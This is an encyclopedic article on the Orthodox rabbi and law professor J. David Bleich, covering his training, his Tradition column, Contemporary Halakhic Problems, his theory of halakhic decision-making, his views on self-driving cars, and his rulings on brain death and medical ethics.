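# J. David Bleich: Orthodox rabbi, scholar of Jewish law and law professor

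## Who is J. David Bleich, and what has he taught and written?

J. David Bleich (born 1936) is an American Orthodox rabbi. He teaches Talmud, the collection of ancient rabbinic legal debate, at Yeshiva University's rabbinical seminary in New York, and Jewish law at the university's Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law. Most of his readers know him from his column in *Tradition*, the journal of the Rabbinical Council of America, where he has surveyed new rabbinic writing on practical questions for more than half a century. Most of his eight-volume series *Contemporary Halakhic Problems* comes from the column. Sochaczewski, who reviewed the newest volume in *Jewish Law* in 2026, thought it hard to name anyone more closely associated with English-language writing on the subject, but also suggested that some readers may need "a mental machete" to get through the prose.

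### Jewish law and the people who decide it

Jewish law, called halakhah in Hebrew, governs prayer, food and the Sabbath, as well as contracts, damages, marriage, divorce and medical treatment. Orthodox Jews hold that God revealed its foundation, the Torah, at Sinai and left the interpretation to human scholars. Those scholars produced the Talmud, then medieval commentaries on it, then codes. The standard reference for practice is still the Shulhan Arukh, which Joseph Caro compiled in the sixteenth century. No state enforces halakhah except through Israel's rabbinic courts, and Bleich (2024) remarks in *Contemporary Halakhic Problems Volume VIII* that no other legal system of comparable scope has survived without police power.

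The old books of Jewish law do not mention elevators or heart transplants. When a question about something new comes up, someone asks a scholar, whose written and reasoned answer is called a responsum. A ruling on what to do in practice is called psak, and a rabbi whose rulings others follow is a posek, or decisor. Ordination (semikhah) certifies that a rabbi has mastered enough of the law to answer everyday questions. A further degree, Yadin Yadin, qualifies its holder to judge civil and family cases, including divorces.

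Norman Lamm, who edited the series in which Bleich's first volume appeared, called responsa the "case law" of Halakhah in the *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol I, Editor's Foreword*, and noted that modern ones often appear in periodicals. There are many of these journals, most in Hebrew. One of them, *No'am*, was founded in Jerusalem in 1959. Jewish Virtual Library's *Halakhic Periodicals* lists some of the subjects *No'am* has covered, including the birth control pill, artificial kidneys, heart transplants and whether the laws of the Torah apply to a Jew on the moon. Bleich's column serves English-speaking readers who, without years of Talmudic study, could not follow this literature unaided.

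### Training

Sources disagree about when and where Bleich was born. The reference entry *Bleich, J. David 1936- (Judah David Bleich)* gives Tarrytown, New York, on August 24, 1936, Posen Library's *J. David Bleich* gives Pennsylvania in 1936, and Friedman, in *Bleich, J. David*, gives Brooklyn in 1941. His schooling settles the year as 1936 but leaves the place uncertain. Friedman also writes that Bleich entered Yeshiva Torah Vodaath in Brooklyn in 1948, was ordained in 1957 and graduated from college in 1960. If he had been born in 1941, he would have been ordained at 15 or 16 and become a college instructor in philosophy at about 21. If he was born in 1936, he reached these stages at more ordinary ages, entering the yeshiva at 11 or 12, being ordained at 20 or 21 and starting to teach philosophy at about 26.

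Bleich has spent nearly his whole career at Yeshiva University, but he trained elsewhere, in yeshivas (Talmudic academies) that carried on the East European style of study in America. He studied at Torah Vodaath, then at Beis Medrash Elyon, an advanced academy in Monsey, New York, and from 1958 to 1962 at the kollel of Yeshiva Chofetz Chaim of Radun. A kollel is an institute for advanced Talmud study, usually after ordination or marriage. He was also a close student of Yaakov Kamenetsky, who headed Torah Vodaath. He received his Yadin Yadin ordination from Mendel Zaks, an heir to the Radun tradition, and Moshe Feinstein, the most influential decisor in postwar America, whose responsa appear often in Bleich's columns.

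Bleich also pursued a secular education. He earned a bachelor's degree at Brooklyn College in 1960, in the middle of his kollel years, then a master's in philosophy at Columbia in 1968 and a doctorate at New York University in 1974. His dissertation was on providence in late medieval Jewish philosophy, meaning whether and how God attends to the lives of particular people. His first book, *Providence in the Philosophy of Gersonides* (1973), examines the same problem in the work of that fourteenth-century French Jewish philosopher.

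### Posts

Bleich's first academic jobs were in philosophy. He was an instructor at Hunter College from 1962 to 1969, and spent a year at Rutgers University at the start of that period. In 1965 he also began teaching at Stern College for Women, an undergraduate college of Yeshiva University, where he became an assistant professor of philosophy in 1972.

In 1969 Bleich joined the Rabbi Isaac Elchanan Theological Seminary (RIETS), the rabbinical school affiliated with Yeshiva University, as a rosh yeshiva, a senior teacher of Talmud. He also heads its Kollel le-Hora'ah, a postgraduate institute for the study of Talmudic jurisprudence and family law. He began teaching at Cardozo in 1979 as a visiting associate professor, and since 1981 he has held Yeshiva University's Herbert and Florence Tenzer chair in Jewish law and ethics. Friedman lists Michael Broyde and Michael Berger, both now scholars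 of Jewish law, among Bleich's students. Bleich's longest appointment outside New York was at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, where he was visiting Gruss Professor from 1991 to 1993, according to Yorkville Synagogue's *About our Rabbi*.

Bleich has held his post as rabbi of Congregation B'nai Jehuda, on Manhattan's Upper East Side, longer than any other. He was already rabbi there when he took over the column in *Tradition*. About a decade ago, YU News' *Life and Works of Two YU Faculty Profiled in Prestigious Volumes* put his tenure at more than fifty years.

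In the preface to *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol. IV*, Bleich explains that parts of the book began as Talmud lessons and seminars for his students at Cardozo and RIETS. A chapter on how far Jewish law recognizes the secular state's power to punish first appeared in the *Cardozo Law Review*.

### The Survey

Before Bleich, Immanuel Jakobovits wrote the column, "Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature", for many years. He gave it up because of the pressure of his duties as Chief Rabbi of Great Britain, and his last instalment appeared in Spring 1968. Sochaczewski counts more than 150 instalments by Bleich "since 1967", but that date is too early. *Tradition*'s archive lists Bleich (1970), in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, under Spring 1970, and the editor's note printed with the piece introduces him as the new head of the department. The note also mentions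 earlier articles of his, and the 1967 date may refer to one of those.

Bleich began his first column by complaining that popular English-language articles on Judaism were multiplying and that many were "distressingly inaccurate". He wrote that the column would review halakhic authorities' decisions on practical questions and follow the journals as they appeared. He then took up six questions, including whether a bill of divorce should include surnames and whether an observant Jew may ride an automatic elevator on the Sabbath.

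The item on a hospital sterilizer shows Bleich's method most clearly. Jewish dietary law keeps meat and milk apart. It also requires separate dishes for them, because a hot vessel absorbs the "taste" of one food and can pass it to the next. A hospital wanted to use one sterilizer for all the dishes in its pediatric and isolation wings because two would cost too much. Bleich explains the answer that Rabbi S. Efratti had published in an Israeli annual.

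Efratti began with the closest case in the Shulhan Arukh. If someone dips a dairy spoon into a new pot of boiling water, empties and refills the pot, and then dips in a meat spoon, the pot can no longer be used for either meat or milk. Hospital plates differ because food reaches them only after it has left the pot in which it cooked, so they absorb less. The taste must also pass from food to plate, from plate to water and from water to machine. By that reasoning, one sterilizer would be enough for both meat and dairy plates. But the plates come back with grease and scraps of food, which the machine in effect cooks. Efratti therefore required the staff to run the machine empty between meat and dairy loads, which purges it because it heats its own water.

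This conflicted with an established custom against purging a vessel back and forth between meat and milk, for fear that people will one day forget to do it. Efratti's solution was to use separate racks for meat and milk dishes, so that changing the rack would remind the staff to purge the machine. Bleich cautions against applying the lenient ruling to home kitchens, because household dishwashers of that period did not heat their own water and home cooks use their cutlery in pots on the stove.

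Bleich also discussed shaving on the intermediate days of a festival, in a review of an article by Aaron Pinchik. The Mishnah, the oldest layer of the Talmud, forbids haircuts on those days so that people will groom themselves before the festival begins. In eighteenth-century Prague, Ezekiel Landau allowed a poor barber to shave a man who had also shaved just before the holiday. Jews who found the Jewish barbers closed had been going to gentile ones, who used razors, which biblical law forbids. Landau wrote that his reasons must stay "concealed in my heart". Bleich pointed out that Pinchik had overlooked a responsum in which Moses Sofer revealed them, but declined to repeat them himself out of respect for Landau's wish.

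The same item ends with Feinstein, who argued that old objections to Landau's leniency no longer applied. Onlookers might once have thought a freshly shaved man had neglected to prepare for the festival, but nobody would think so now that beardless men shave every day. Feinstein himself permitted shaving only in cases of great need or discomfort, but he found no fault with men who shaved to look neat.

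Elsewhere Bleich mostly reports other scholars' views. In another early column he summarized an article by Ovadiah Yosef, then newly appointed Sephardic Chief Rabbi of Tel Aviv, on whether Jews today must live in the land of Israel. Yosef had sorted earlier authorities into five positions. The thirteenth-century scholar Nachmanides counted residence there as a commandment still in force. Feinstein read even Nachmanides as meaning that a Jew who lives there fulfils a commandment, though no one is obliged to go. Yosef disagreed sharply and held that the duty binds every God-fearing Jew. Bleich states both views and moves on to when a family begins to mourn if nobody will dig the grave, a question that a cemetery strike in New York had just raised. He cites articles by Meir Amsel and Chananya Dreisinger, who hold that mourning starts once the family has handed the body over to the cemetery,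 and notes that Fabian Schonfeld takes a conflicting view in another article.

Lamm observed that Bleich limits himself to authorities whom observant Jews widely recognize as decisors, but includes as many of their views as he can and does not hide his own.

Bleich's column covered a wide range of subjects from the start. The Fall 1971 column discusses moving to Israel against one's parents' wishes, caesarean delivery after the mother has died, baby formula on Passover and medical questions about the Sabbath. By 2025 a single subject could fill two issues. *Survey of Recent Halakhic Literature* (Bleich, 2025) discusses the sanctions of Rabbenu Tam and their modern counterparts, and a second part followed that summer. Under Jewish law, a living husband must give his wife a get, or bill of divorce, before she can remarry, and a wife left without one is an agunah. Rabbenu Tam, a twelfth-century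 French authority, proposed that the community shun a husband who refuses to give a get.

Bleich had written about the agunah early on. In the column that discussed Yosef and the cemetery strike, he also reviewed how soldiers leaving for war authorized a divorce in advance, in case they went missing. By the twentieth century the difficulty was home leave, since a husband who has been alone with his wife may have cancelled the document. Chaim Ozer Grodzinski of Vilna made each soldier renew his authorization after every furlough. Yechezkel Abramsky in London thought this unnecessary, because a man who gives such a divorce to protect his wife has no reason to revoke it.

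*Tradition*'s next issue after the 2025 study, a double issue for Fall 2025 and Winter 2026, was devoted to the late British Chief Rabbi Jonathan Sacks and did not include a Survey.

### The books

*Contemporary Halakhic Problems* began in 1977 as a way to keep the columns available for longer. KTAV published the first volume with Yeshiva University Press, in Lamm's Library of Jewish Law and Ethics. Nine chapters of *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol I* gather short discussions by area, such as the synagogue, dietary law and marriage. Seven more are full studies of single topics: electricity, daylight saving time and morning prayer, the revival of Temple sacrifice, conversion, the status of Black Jews, abortion and the criteria of death.

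Further volumes came out in 1983, 1989, 1995, 2005, 2012, 2016 and 2024, though the university's faculty pages still list only five. The series shifted toward long analysis, which made up nearly all of the content by the fourth volume. Bleich wrote in that volume that it was for readers with some background in rabbinic literature who lack the skill or time to work through the responsa themselves, and that he was not offering them rulings.

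All fourteen chapters of the eighth volume started in the Survey, and Bleich revised and expanded them for the book. They cover topics including refrigerators on the Sabbath, self-driving cars, the assignment of ventilators, the disposition of fertilized ova, cannabis, and whether a pineapple counts as the fruit of a tree. The longest series of pandemic questions ranges from prayer services held on porches to whether parents owe tuition to a school that has closed.

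His other books are mostly about medicine and philosophy. On medicine, he edited *Jewish Bioethics* (1979) with the physician Fred Rosner and wrote *Judaism and Healing* (1980), *Time of Death in Jewish Law* (1991) and the two volumes of *Bioethical Dilemmas* (1998 and 2006). *With Perfect Faith* (1983) is an anthology on the foundations of Jewish belief, and *The Philosophical Quest* collects essays on philosophy, ethics and law. In 2015 the academic publisher Brill published *Where Halakhah and Philosophy Meet*, a selection of his essays with an intellectual portrait. He wrote *Jewish Law and Contemporary Issues* with Arthur J. Jacobson. He also wrote a book on DNA evidence and a four-volume Hebrew series called *Be-Netivot ha-Halakhah*. *Bircas ha-Chammah* (1980) is about a blessing over the sun that Jews recite every twenty-eight years, and it appeared a few months before the 1981 recitation.

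## How does Bleich think Jewish law should be decided?

Bleich opens his eighth volume with a long essay on method, which Sochaczewski considers the fullest statement of his legal philosophy so far. It starts from the premise that the revelation at Sinai included the rules for interpreting the Torah, and that nobody can amend or repeal the Torah or those rules. Bleich thinks that anyone who studies halakhah has to reason from this premise but doesn't have to believe it, just as an American lawyer who considers the separation of powers a bad idea still has to judge a presidential order by it.

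The revelation included an Oral Law, and Bleich argues that the written text makes no sense without it. Exodus 22 seems to give three conflicting rules for someone who was looking after another person's property when it disappeared: he swears an oath and owes nothing, he repays the owner, or he pays double. The oral tradition resolves the conflict by applying the rules to different kinds of keeper and limiting the double payment to particular circumstances.

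### A fixed law with human interpreters

Bleich holds that God no longer settles legal questions after Sinai. He cites a Talmudic story in which Rabbi Eliezer, outvoted on a point of ritual law, works miracles and summons a heavenly voice in his support, but his colleagues are not persuaded. A prophet who claims to resolve a legal dispute by prophecy shows himself to be a false prophet.

Bleich thinks human interpreters must reason from the sources to a conclusion. He calls it a "travesty" to start with the answer one wants and then look for arguments. He quotes a Talmudic saying, "Let the law pierce the mountain", to mean that a scholar must accept the conclusion the sources lead to, even if he would have preferred another.

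This also rules out arguments from policy. A judge who decides a case by the purpose of a law must know that purpose. Where neither the Written nor the Oral Law states it, any account of it is speculation, which Bleich does not accept as a basis for legal decisions. He accepts that a rule may therefore apply in ways that seem quite divorced from its purpose.

Bleich contrasts Jewish law at length with American constitutional law. He jokes that he became a law professor because as a young man he felt an urge to be a Conservative clergyman. (Conservative Judaism gives its rabbis more freedom to adapt halakhah.) An American jurist, he writes, often starts with a clear result in mind, chosen for reasons of ideology, policy or practical effect, and then finds precedents to support it. Lawyers consider this proper. A lawyer may argue that giving a get is not a religious act under the First Amendment,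 or that it is one but a civil court should still enforce a promise to give it. Either argument is acceptable if it is plausible, because on this view the Constitution has no single correct meaning.

Bleich discusses racial segregation in the same terms. The Supreme Court held in *Plessy v. Ferguson* that separate facilities could be equal, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* that they could not. If the psychological burden of segregation demonstrably creates inequality, the *Plessy* court was wrong. If the question is one of judgment, Bleich says, the two courts judged differently and nobody can say which was right.

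Many American judges would reject this picture of their work. Bleich answers that even originalists, who look to the Constitution's original meaning, concede that it means what the Supreme Court says it means. He also believes that God made the Torah ambiguous on purpose and that, like the Constitution, it supports conflicting readings, so the two systems differ mainly in whether a judge may aim at a result.

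When a fixed law causes hardship, Bleich allows two remedies, neither of which reinterprets the law. Rabbis can legislate, within narrow limits, or people can change the facts so that a different rule applies. For example, the Torah requires the owner of a firstborn male animal to offer it in the Temple, which no longer stands, so owners sell the pregnant mother to a non-Jew, whose animals the rule does not cover. Similarly, a financier who may not charge interest can use a *hetter iska*, a contract that turns the loan into a joint venture and lets him take a profit. People design such devices with a result in mind, which Bleich permits because the devices change the transaction without changing what the law means.

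### Three kinds of psak

Bleich sorts rulings (psak) into three kinds and gives them his own names. Substantive psak establishes what the rules and principles are. Adjudicative psak chooses between conflicting opinions or precedents, and most rulings do this in some way. Prophylactic psak is advice that lets people avoid needing a definitive ruling. Bleich also calls it "halakhic punting" and considers it an art in itself.

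Substantive psak has three forms: deduction from the sources, issue-spotting and theoretical analysis. In deduction, a scholar who has mastered the Talmud and the codes reasons to an answer that seems to him as inescapable as the conclusion of a syllogism. To explain why deduction matters, Bleich cites Judah Loew of Prague, the sixteenth-century rabbi known as the Maharal, who preferred that a rabbi work from the Talmud and risk a mistake rather than look up the correct answer in the Shulhan Arukh. Bleich was astounded when he first read this, but came to agree that looking up answers would stunt the process of deduction. He concedes that the Shulhan Arukh became the accepted authority, and sees divine providence in this, since few scholars today could manage without it.

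Issue-spotting is a law-school term for working out which legal questions a set of facts raises. Bleich takes an example from a book by Abraham Kornfein. Fifty-five kosher chicken legs are cooking in a pot when someone throws in a non-kosher one. A forbidden food loses its legal effect when mixed with sixty times as much permitted food, and 55 to 1 falls short. But the non-kosher bone doesn't count as forbidden food because it gives off no taste, while the kosher bones count as permitted food because they absorb taste. The fifty-five whole legs should therefore be compared with only the meat of the non-kosher leg.

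If the legs weigh the same and a fraction *b* of each is bone, the ratio is 55 ÷ (1 − *b*), which reaches 60 when *b* is one-twelfth, or about 8.3%. If a leg is one-fifth bone, the ratio is 68.75 to 1, and forty-eight kosher legs would have been enough. Bleich gives no figure for the bone but says the ratio is certainly above sixty. Chicken legs are well over one-twelfth bone, so the pot is kosher.

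He also tells a story, possibly apocryphal, about Chaim Soloveitchik of Brisk, a famous analyst of the Talmud, and an unnamed Polish rabbi. A Jewish woman and a non-Jewish woman are cooking meat outdoors, and some of the non-kosher food spills into the kosher pot. Nobody knows whether there is sixty times as much kosher food as non-kosher food. The Polish rabbi permits the mixture because both foods are meat, and biblical law requires only a kosher majority when the foods are of one kind. The sixty-to-one rule is then only rabbinic, and a doubt about a rabbinic rule is resolved leniently.

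Soloveitchik replies that the non-Jewish woman would not have salted her meat to remove the blood. Blood and meat are different kinds of food, so the sixty-to-one rule is biblical here and the doubt must be resolved strictly. The Polish rabbi concedes, and Soloveitchik tells him he is wrong again, because most decisors hold that only rabbinic law forbids cooked blood. However, nobody slaughtered the animal properly, so its blood might also count as carrion, and cooking does not weaken that ban. But the medieval commentaries called Tosafot exclude blood from the ban on carrion, so the food is permitted. In another version, the animal came from a Jewish butcher, who had slaughtered it properly but found an injury that made it unkosher. Biblical law forbids the blood of such an animal, so the answer changes again.

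Theoretical analysis examines the nature of a rule. Suppose a man forgets the evening prayer at the end of the Sabbath and must make up for it by saying the central prayer twice on Sunday morning. On Saturday night that prayer includes a passage marking the end of the Sabbath. If he has not yet said the separate blessing over wine, he needs to know which of his two Sunday prayers should include the passage. If the passage belongs to the Saturday evening service, it goes in the second prayer, which replaces the one he missed. The *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard modern commentary on part of the Shulhan Arukh, rules this way. If the passage belongs to the first prayer after the Sabbath, whenever that is, it goes in the first. Soloveitchik and an earlier authority, Akiva Eger, took this view. Bleich adds that such a distinction has meaning only if it affects practice somewhere.

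### "Rabbi Google"

Bleich thinks that deciding Jewish law takes more than applying principles to facts. Otherwise, he writes, a properly programmed computer could issue rulings, and "Rabbi Google" might be the recognized authority. He considers software an invaluable tool, like the printed encyclopedias of halakhah, but thinks a decisor needs far more, including a talent that training can develop but cannot supply.

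Bleich illustrates the talent with homemade hallah, the Sabbath and festival bread, that tasted odd to him at a family celebration. Dough counts as bread only if water makes up most of the liquid in it. The hostess knew this and used more water than fruit juice, but she also added sugar. Granulated sugar is the dried sap of sugarcane, so Bleich gives it the legal status of juice, and the sugar and juice together came to more than the water. The hostess had not thought to count the sugar as juice.

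Yet a page after the remark about Google, Bleich describes the human brain as a "computer" loaded with legal and methodological information, and says that scholars' conclusions depend on how their intellects have been "programmed". This weakens his case against the machine. If a decisor's brain is a programmed computer, the hallah example shows only that a good program has to do more than match words to rules. Bleich's theology supports a stronger objection, though he does not make it in this passage. It holds that God gave the work of interpretation to human beings, which is why Rabbi Eliezer's colleagues could ignore a voice from heaven. Presumably they could ignore a computer for the same reason.

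### When qualified scholars disagree

The Talmud says of the rival schools of Hillel and Shammai that "these and those are the words of the living God." Bleich takes this almost literally. He argues that since God left the text ambiguous and made human minds different, God must have intended able scholars to reach opposite conclusions, and that both conclusions are true as Torah. He calls this a doctrine of "limited scholarly infallibility".

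People still need to know what to do. In ancient times the Great Sanhedrin, the high court in Jerusalem, could issue rulings that bound everyone, but until it ruled on a question, each town followed its own court. Rabbi Eliezer held that the Sabbath restrictions did not apply to preparations for a circumcision, so people in his town felled trees and boiled water for one on the Sabbath, though the same acts were capital offences in a neighbouring town.

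Not all of Bleich's comparisons support his view. He mentions people who see different figures in the same inkblot, none of whom has to be mistaken. He also mentions two orthopedists who read the same X-ray differently, and says that one is right and the other wrong.

Sochaczewski objects that the Torah itself allows for error by the highest court, the Great Sanhedrin. Leviticus 4 prescribes a sacrifice for when the people sin because that court has misjudged the law. He concedes that two medieval works, the *Kuzari* and Nachmanides' commentary on Deuteronomy, may support Bleich.

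Bleich attaches conditions to infallibility. The scholar must have mastered the whole of halakhah and accept it as revealed, and he must apply its rules of interpretation objectively and honestly. Infallibility does not cover a scholar who misreads a code or draws a careless analogy. Bleich could therefore say that the sacrifice is for occasions when the Sanhedrin failed to meet these conditions, perhaps by overlooking a source. That would remove the contradiction, but it would make the doctrine much weaker, because it would cover only rulings free of such mistakes, and nobody could be sure at the time which rulings those were. His distinction between theoretical truth and practical law does not remove the contradiction, since the sacrifice is for people who acted on a ruling.

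The other dispute is about Menachem ha-Meiri, a medieval commentator whose work on the Talmud was largely unknown until the twentieth century. Bleich will study Meiri but gives his views little weight in a ruling. He cites Joseph B. Soloveitchik, Chaim's grandson and a leading American authority, who called the manuscripts a "mere curiosity" when it came to deciding the law.

Bleich bases this view on masorah, the chain of transmission from teacher to student. Scholars since about 1500 have generally deferred to those who came before. Bleich explains that expulsions, plagues and poverty had interrupted the long apprenticeships through which each generation passed on all it knew, so later scholars recognized that they had received less. This deference then became part of the masorah. In his view, a medieval opinion that played no part in this process does not gain authority when someone discovers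 the manuscript.

Sochaczewski notes that most of Meiri's writings turned up in a library in Parma and not, as Bleich writes, in the Cairo Genizah, a store of old manuscripts. This does not affect Bleich's argument, because the work was missing from the tradition either way. Sochaczewski's main objection is that Bleich should have mentioned the authorities who disagree. The *Mishnah Berurah* took Meiri's positions into account. According to a survey by Uri Tieger, Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), the Bnei Brak authority known as the Hazon Ish, would have done so too, since he was willing to use newly found sources once convinced that they were authentic.

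Bleich's qualifications help him less here. He accepts that Meiri is worth studying, but Sochaczewski's examples concern rulings. By Bleich's own account, both the Shulhan Arukh and deference to earlier scholars became part of the masorah because they were widely accepted. If major decisors now use Meiri's work, it may be becoming part of the masorah in the same way. Bleich would have to show that their use of it is not yet wide enough, or that a broken chain of transmission cannot be repaired.

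### The self-driving car

In 2019 Bleich published "Autonomous Automobiles and the Trolley Problem" in *Tradition*, and it became the second chapter of the eighth volume. In the trolley problem, which comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen, and the driver can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one man who was in no danger. The designer of a self-driving car has to decide in advance what the car will do in a similar emergency.

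In *Sacrificing the Few to Save the Many*, Bleich (2010) asked whether Jewish law would have allowed the air force to shoot down United Flight 93, the fourth plane hijacked on September 11, 2001. He began with a passage in the Palestinian Talmud about a group whose enemies threaten to kill everyone unless it hands over one member. The group may not choose someone to hand over. If the enemies name a person, Rabbi Yohanan permits the group to surrender him, while Resh Lakish permits it only if he is also guilty of a capital crime. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, sided with Resh Lakish, even though the named man will die whatever the group does. Bleich infers that it is wrong to kill one person to save many others, even if that person has only a short time left to live.

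The case closest to the trolley problem comes from Karelitz, who imagined in *Chazon Ish on Sanhedrin #25* that someone shoots an arrow at a crowd and a bystander can deflect it so that it kills only one person. Deflecting it might count as an act of rescue, since the bystander means to save the crowd and the one death is incidental. But the bystander also kills the man directly, which is worse than handing him over. Karelitz left the question open. Chaim Jachter, in his article series *Self Driving Cars*, repeats a report that the question came from a taxi driver in Haifa whose brakes had failed on a hill and who had steered away from a group of people and killed one man.

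Bleich rejects the comparison with rescue. A doctor who can treat only some of the injured does not endanger the others, whereas a person who deflects the arrow endangers someone who was safe. Bleich therefore agrees with Eliezer Waldenberg, a decisor who considered Karelitz's case and ruled that the bystander must do nothing. On the same grounds, he would not allow the air force to shoot down the plane. Anyone may kill a hijacker to stop him, but the passengers threaten nobody and may not be killed even though they are about to die. Jachter (2021), in *Self Driving Cars*, agrees about ordinary cases but argues that an attack on the country is a matter of war, in which a government has wider powers.

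According to Jachter, the 2019 article applies the rule very strictly. The driver must stay passive even if the one person he would hit by swerving was going to die anyway. Even the man who shot the arrow may not deflect it. Bleich supports this with a comment in Tosafot about someone who has stuck dough to an oven wall on the Sabbath. Biblical law forbids baking, but removing the dough before it bakes breaks a rabbinic rule. Tosafot suggest that if he leaves it there to obey the rabbis, he is not guilty of baking. Jachter finds the extension to murder "startling" and notes that the Talmud concludes that the man should remove the dough. Yona Reiss, head of the Chicago rabbinical court, argues that the archer may have a duty to reduce his five murders to one.

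Bleich argues that programming a car is different because the programmer acts before anyone is in danger. Jachter reports that Bleich relies on a ruling by the sixteenth-century authority Moses Isserles, known as the Rama, in his notes to the Shulhan Arukh (Hoshen Mishpat 388:2). A man may build a barrier to keep a flood out of his field, even though the water will then flow into his neighbour's, but once the water has entered his own field he may not divert it there. Ezekiel Landau later allowed a bystander to take such precautions as well. By this reasoning, a programmer may instruct the car to save as many lives as possible, although a driver in the same emergency would not be allowed to turn the wheel.

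Yosef Sprung and colleagues at an institute led by the decisor Asher Weiss have reached the same conclusion. They argue that the programmer is trying to improve the survival chances of a "statistical man" and never chooses between actual people.

Reiss doubts that a rule about property can decide who lives and who dies, and he proposes a flood case that is closer to the car's. Suppose a man installs a system that waits until water enters his field and then automatically diverts it into his neighbour's. He may not divert the water himself at that point, so it seems wrong for him to arrange it in advance. This is a serious difficulty for Bleich, because the Rama's barrier is already in place when the flood arrives, whereas the car turns towards its victim after the emergency has begun. Sprung can reply that before any accident happens, the rule improves everyone's chances, including those of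 the person who is eventually killed. But that is close to an argument from policy, and Bleich could not base a ruling on it alone.

Bleich forbids programming a car to drive off a cliff and kill its driver to avoid hitting a full bus head-on, even though more people would survive. He relies on Rabbi Akiva's ruling that if two travellers in a desert have only enough water for one, the owner of the water should drink it, because his own life comes first. Bleich also holds that a person may not kill himself to save others. Jachter replies that a formidable group of rabbinic authorities would permit the sacrifice if the driver was going to die in any case.

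## What has Bleich argued about medicine, death and human reproduction?

In *Of Cerebral, Respiratory and Cardiac Death*, Bleich (1989) states the premise behind his medical writing, that human life has infinite value and so does every moment of it, whatever its quality. The rule against killing one person to save others therefore protects a dying patient whose organs someone else needs. Doctors can assess a patient's condition and whether a treatment would help, but whether they ought to give it is a question of values, which Bleich does not think medical training equips anyone to answer.

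Patients also have limited authority over their own bodies. Jewish law forbids people to wound themselves, so even an operation the patient wants needs a justification. The law exempts medical treatment, and in a 1998 column on cloning, Bleich argues that this exemption can also cover wounding one person to treat another. Danger to life suspends the ban on wounding altogether, along with most other prohibitions.

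But the danger has to threaten an actual patient, whom rabbis call a *holeh le-faneinu*, "a sick person before us". Ezekiel Landau allowed an autopsy only if someone else in the community had the same disease and might benefit from the findings, as Loike, Flaum and Kadish (2026) explain in *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life*. Karelitz extended the category to epidemics, and Asher Weiss argues that medical knowledge now spreads so fast that there is always a patient "before us". Bleich uses the category more strictly, and he reasons similarly in his advice on fetal tissue.

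### When is a person dead?

Bleich first addressed the definition of death in 1973. His *Establishing Criteria of Death* explains that, in the traditional view, a person dies when the soul leaves the body. Nobody can observe this, so the law must rely on physical signs. For most of history, breathing and heartbeat stopped at nearly the same time. But a ventilator can now supply oxygen to the heart of someone whose brain no longer controls breathing. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published criteria for recognizing such patients, and most American states later accepted "brain death" as legal death.

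Bleich calls this "semantic sleight of hand". Relatives who would feel guilty about ending a patient's treatment feel no guilt about ending a corpse's, so in his view the new term lets everyone avoid a moral decision. He quotes the Harvard committee's chairman, who admitted that its members "felt we could not define death", and points out that their report was titled "A Definition of Irreversible Coma".

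His main source is a Talmudic discussion (Yoma 85a) of a building that collapses on the Sabbath. Rescuers must dig for anyone who may be alive but stop once they know the person is dead. One opinion requires them to uncover the victim as far as the nose to check for breath, and the other as far as the chest to check for a heartbeat. Maimonides and the Shulhan Arukh follow the first opinion, and a literal reading makes breath the only test.

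Bleich finds that reading attractive but rejects it because of two comments by Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator. Rashi limits the discussion to a victim who lies as still as a corpse. He also explains that rescuers check the nose because "at times life is not recognizable at the heart". Bleich infers that both opinions treat a heartbeat as a sign of life and disagree only about whether rescuers can reliably detect one from outside. Because the heart moves, he considers a patient whose heart beats to be alive. In his view, death requires the end of all vital motion, which in practice means that both breathing and heartbeat have stopped.

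Zevi Ashkenazi, an authority of around 1700 known as Hakham Tsevi, read Rashi the same way. He also famously ruled that a chicken in which nobody could find a heart was kosher. He reasoned that nothing lives without a heart, so somebody must have lost this one while cleaning the bird. Jonathan Eybeschutz objected that some other organ might have pumped the blood. Bleich notes that even Eybeschutz assumed something had to perform the heart's function.

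The best-known Orthodox advocate of accepting brain death as death was Moshe Tendler, a rabbi and bacteriologist who was Feinstein's son-in-law. He based one of his arguments on a rule in the Mishnah (Oholot 1:6) that an animal is dead once its head is cut off, even if the body still twitches. Tendler described the complete destruction of the brain as "physiological decapitation", according to *Jewish Law Responds to American Law*.

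Bleich answers that these patients' brains are not completely destroyed. Autopsies find that part of the tissue has liquefied, but never all of it, and researchers have found hormonal activity in the brain after the diagnosis. The tests show a loss of function, but Jewish law distinguishes an organ that has stopped working from one that is gone. It forbids the meat of an animal whose liver has been removed, but permits it if the liver is present and doesn't work.

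In his notes, Bleich gives conflicting reasons why decapitation counts as death. In one, he explains that heavy bleeding turns any remaining movement, including the heartbeat, into a spasm, and adds that even a totally liquefied brain would not be equivalent to decapitation. In another, he says that severing the head breaks up the organism, and allows that total destruction of the brain tissue might arguably do the same. If the second reason is right, Bleich and Tendler agree on the principle and differ over how much of the brain must die.

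### The case for breathing

The Israeli Chief Rabbinate made a stronger case, which does not depend on comparing the patient to a headless animal. In November 1986 it answered a request from Hadassah Hospital in Jerusalem, which wanted to transplant hearts. Bleich shows from the rabbis' documents that they held that a person dies when he stops breathing for good, although the press reported that they had accepted brain death. Abraham Steinberg, the physician who wrote a background paper for them, treated the destruction of the brain stem, which controls breathing, only as proof that breathing would not return.

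*Organ Donation and Halakhah* (Brody, 2026) describes the tests the Rabbinate requires. Doctors wait long enough to confirm the cause of the injury, check for reflexes, establish that the patient cannot breathe unaided, and use imaging to show that no blood reaches the brain. Supporters cite Genesis 2:7, where God breathes life into Adam, and the Talmud's test at the nose.

Bleich thinks this definition leads to an absurd result. A polio patient who will never again breathe without an iron lung would count as dead, even while holding a conversation. Rosner and Tendler, in *Definition of Death in Judaism*, avoid this by applying the breathing test only to someone who "appears dead", meaning someone who neither moves nor responds. Bleich replies that rabbinic literature nowhere makes consciousness a sign of life, and that a completely paralysed patient on a ventilator would still fail the test.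 He also cites a Talmudic passage (Gittin 70b) that treats a man with a severed windpipe as alive, though he cannot breathe, by letting him authorize a divorce. Rosner and Tendler could answer that this man does not appear dead, since he can signal what he wants.

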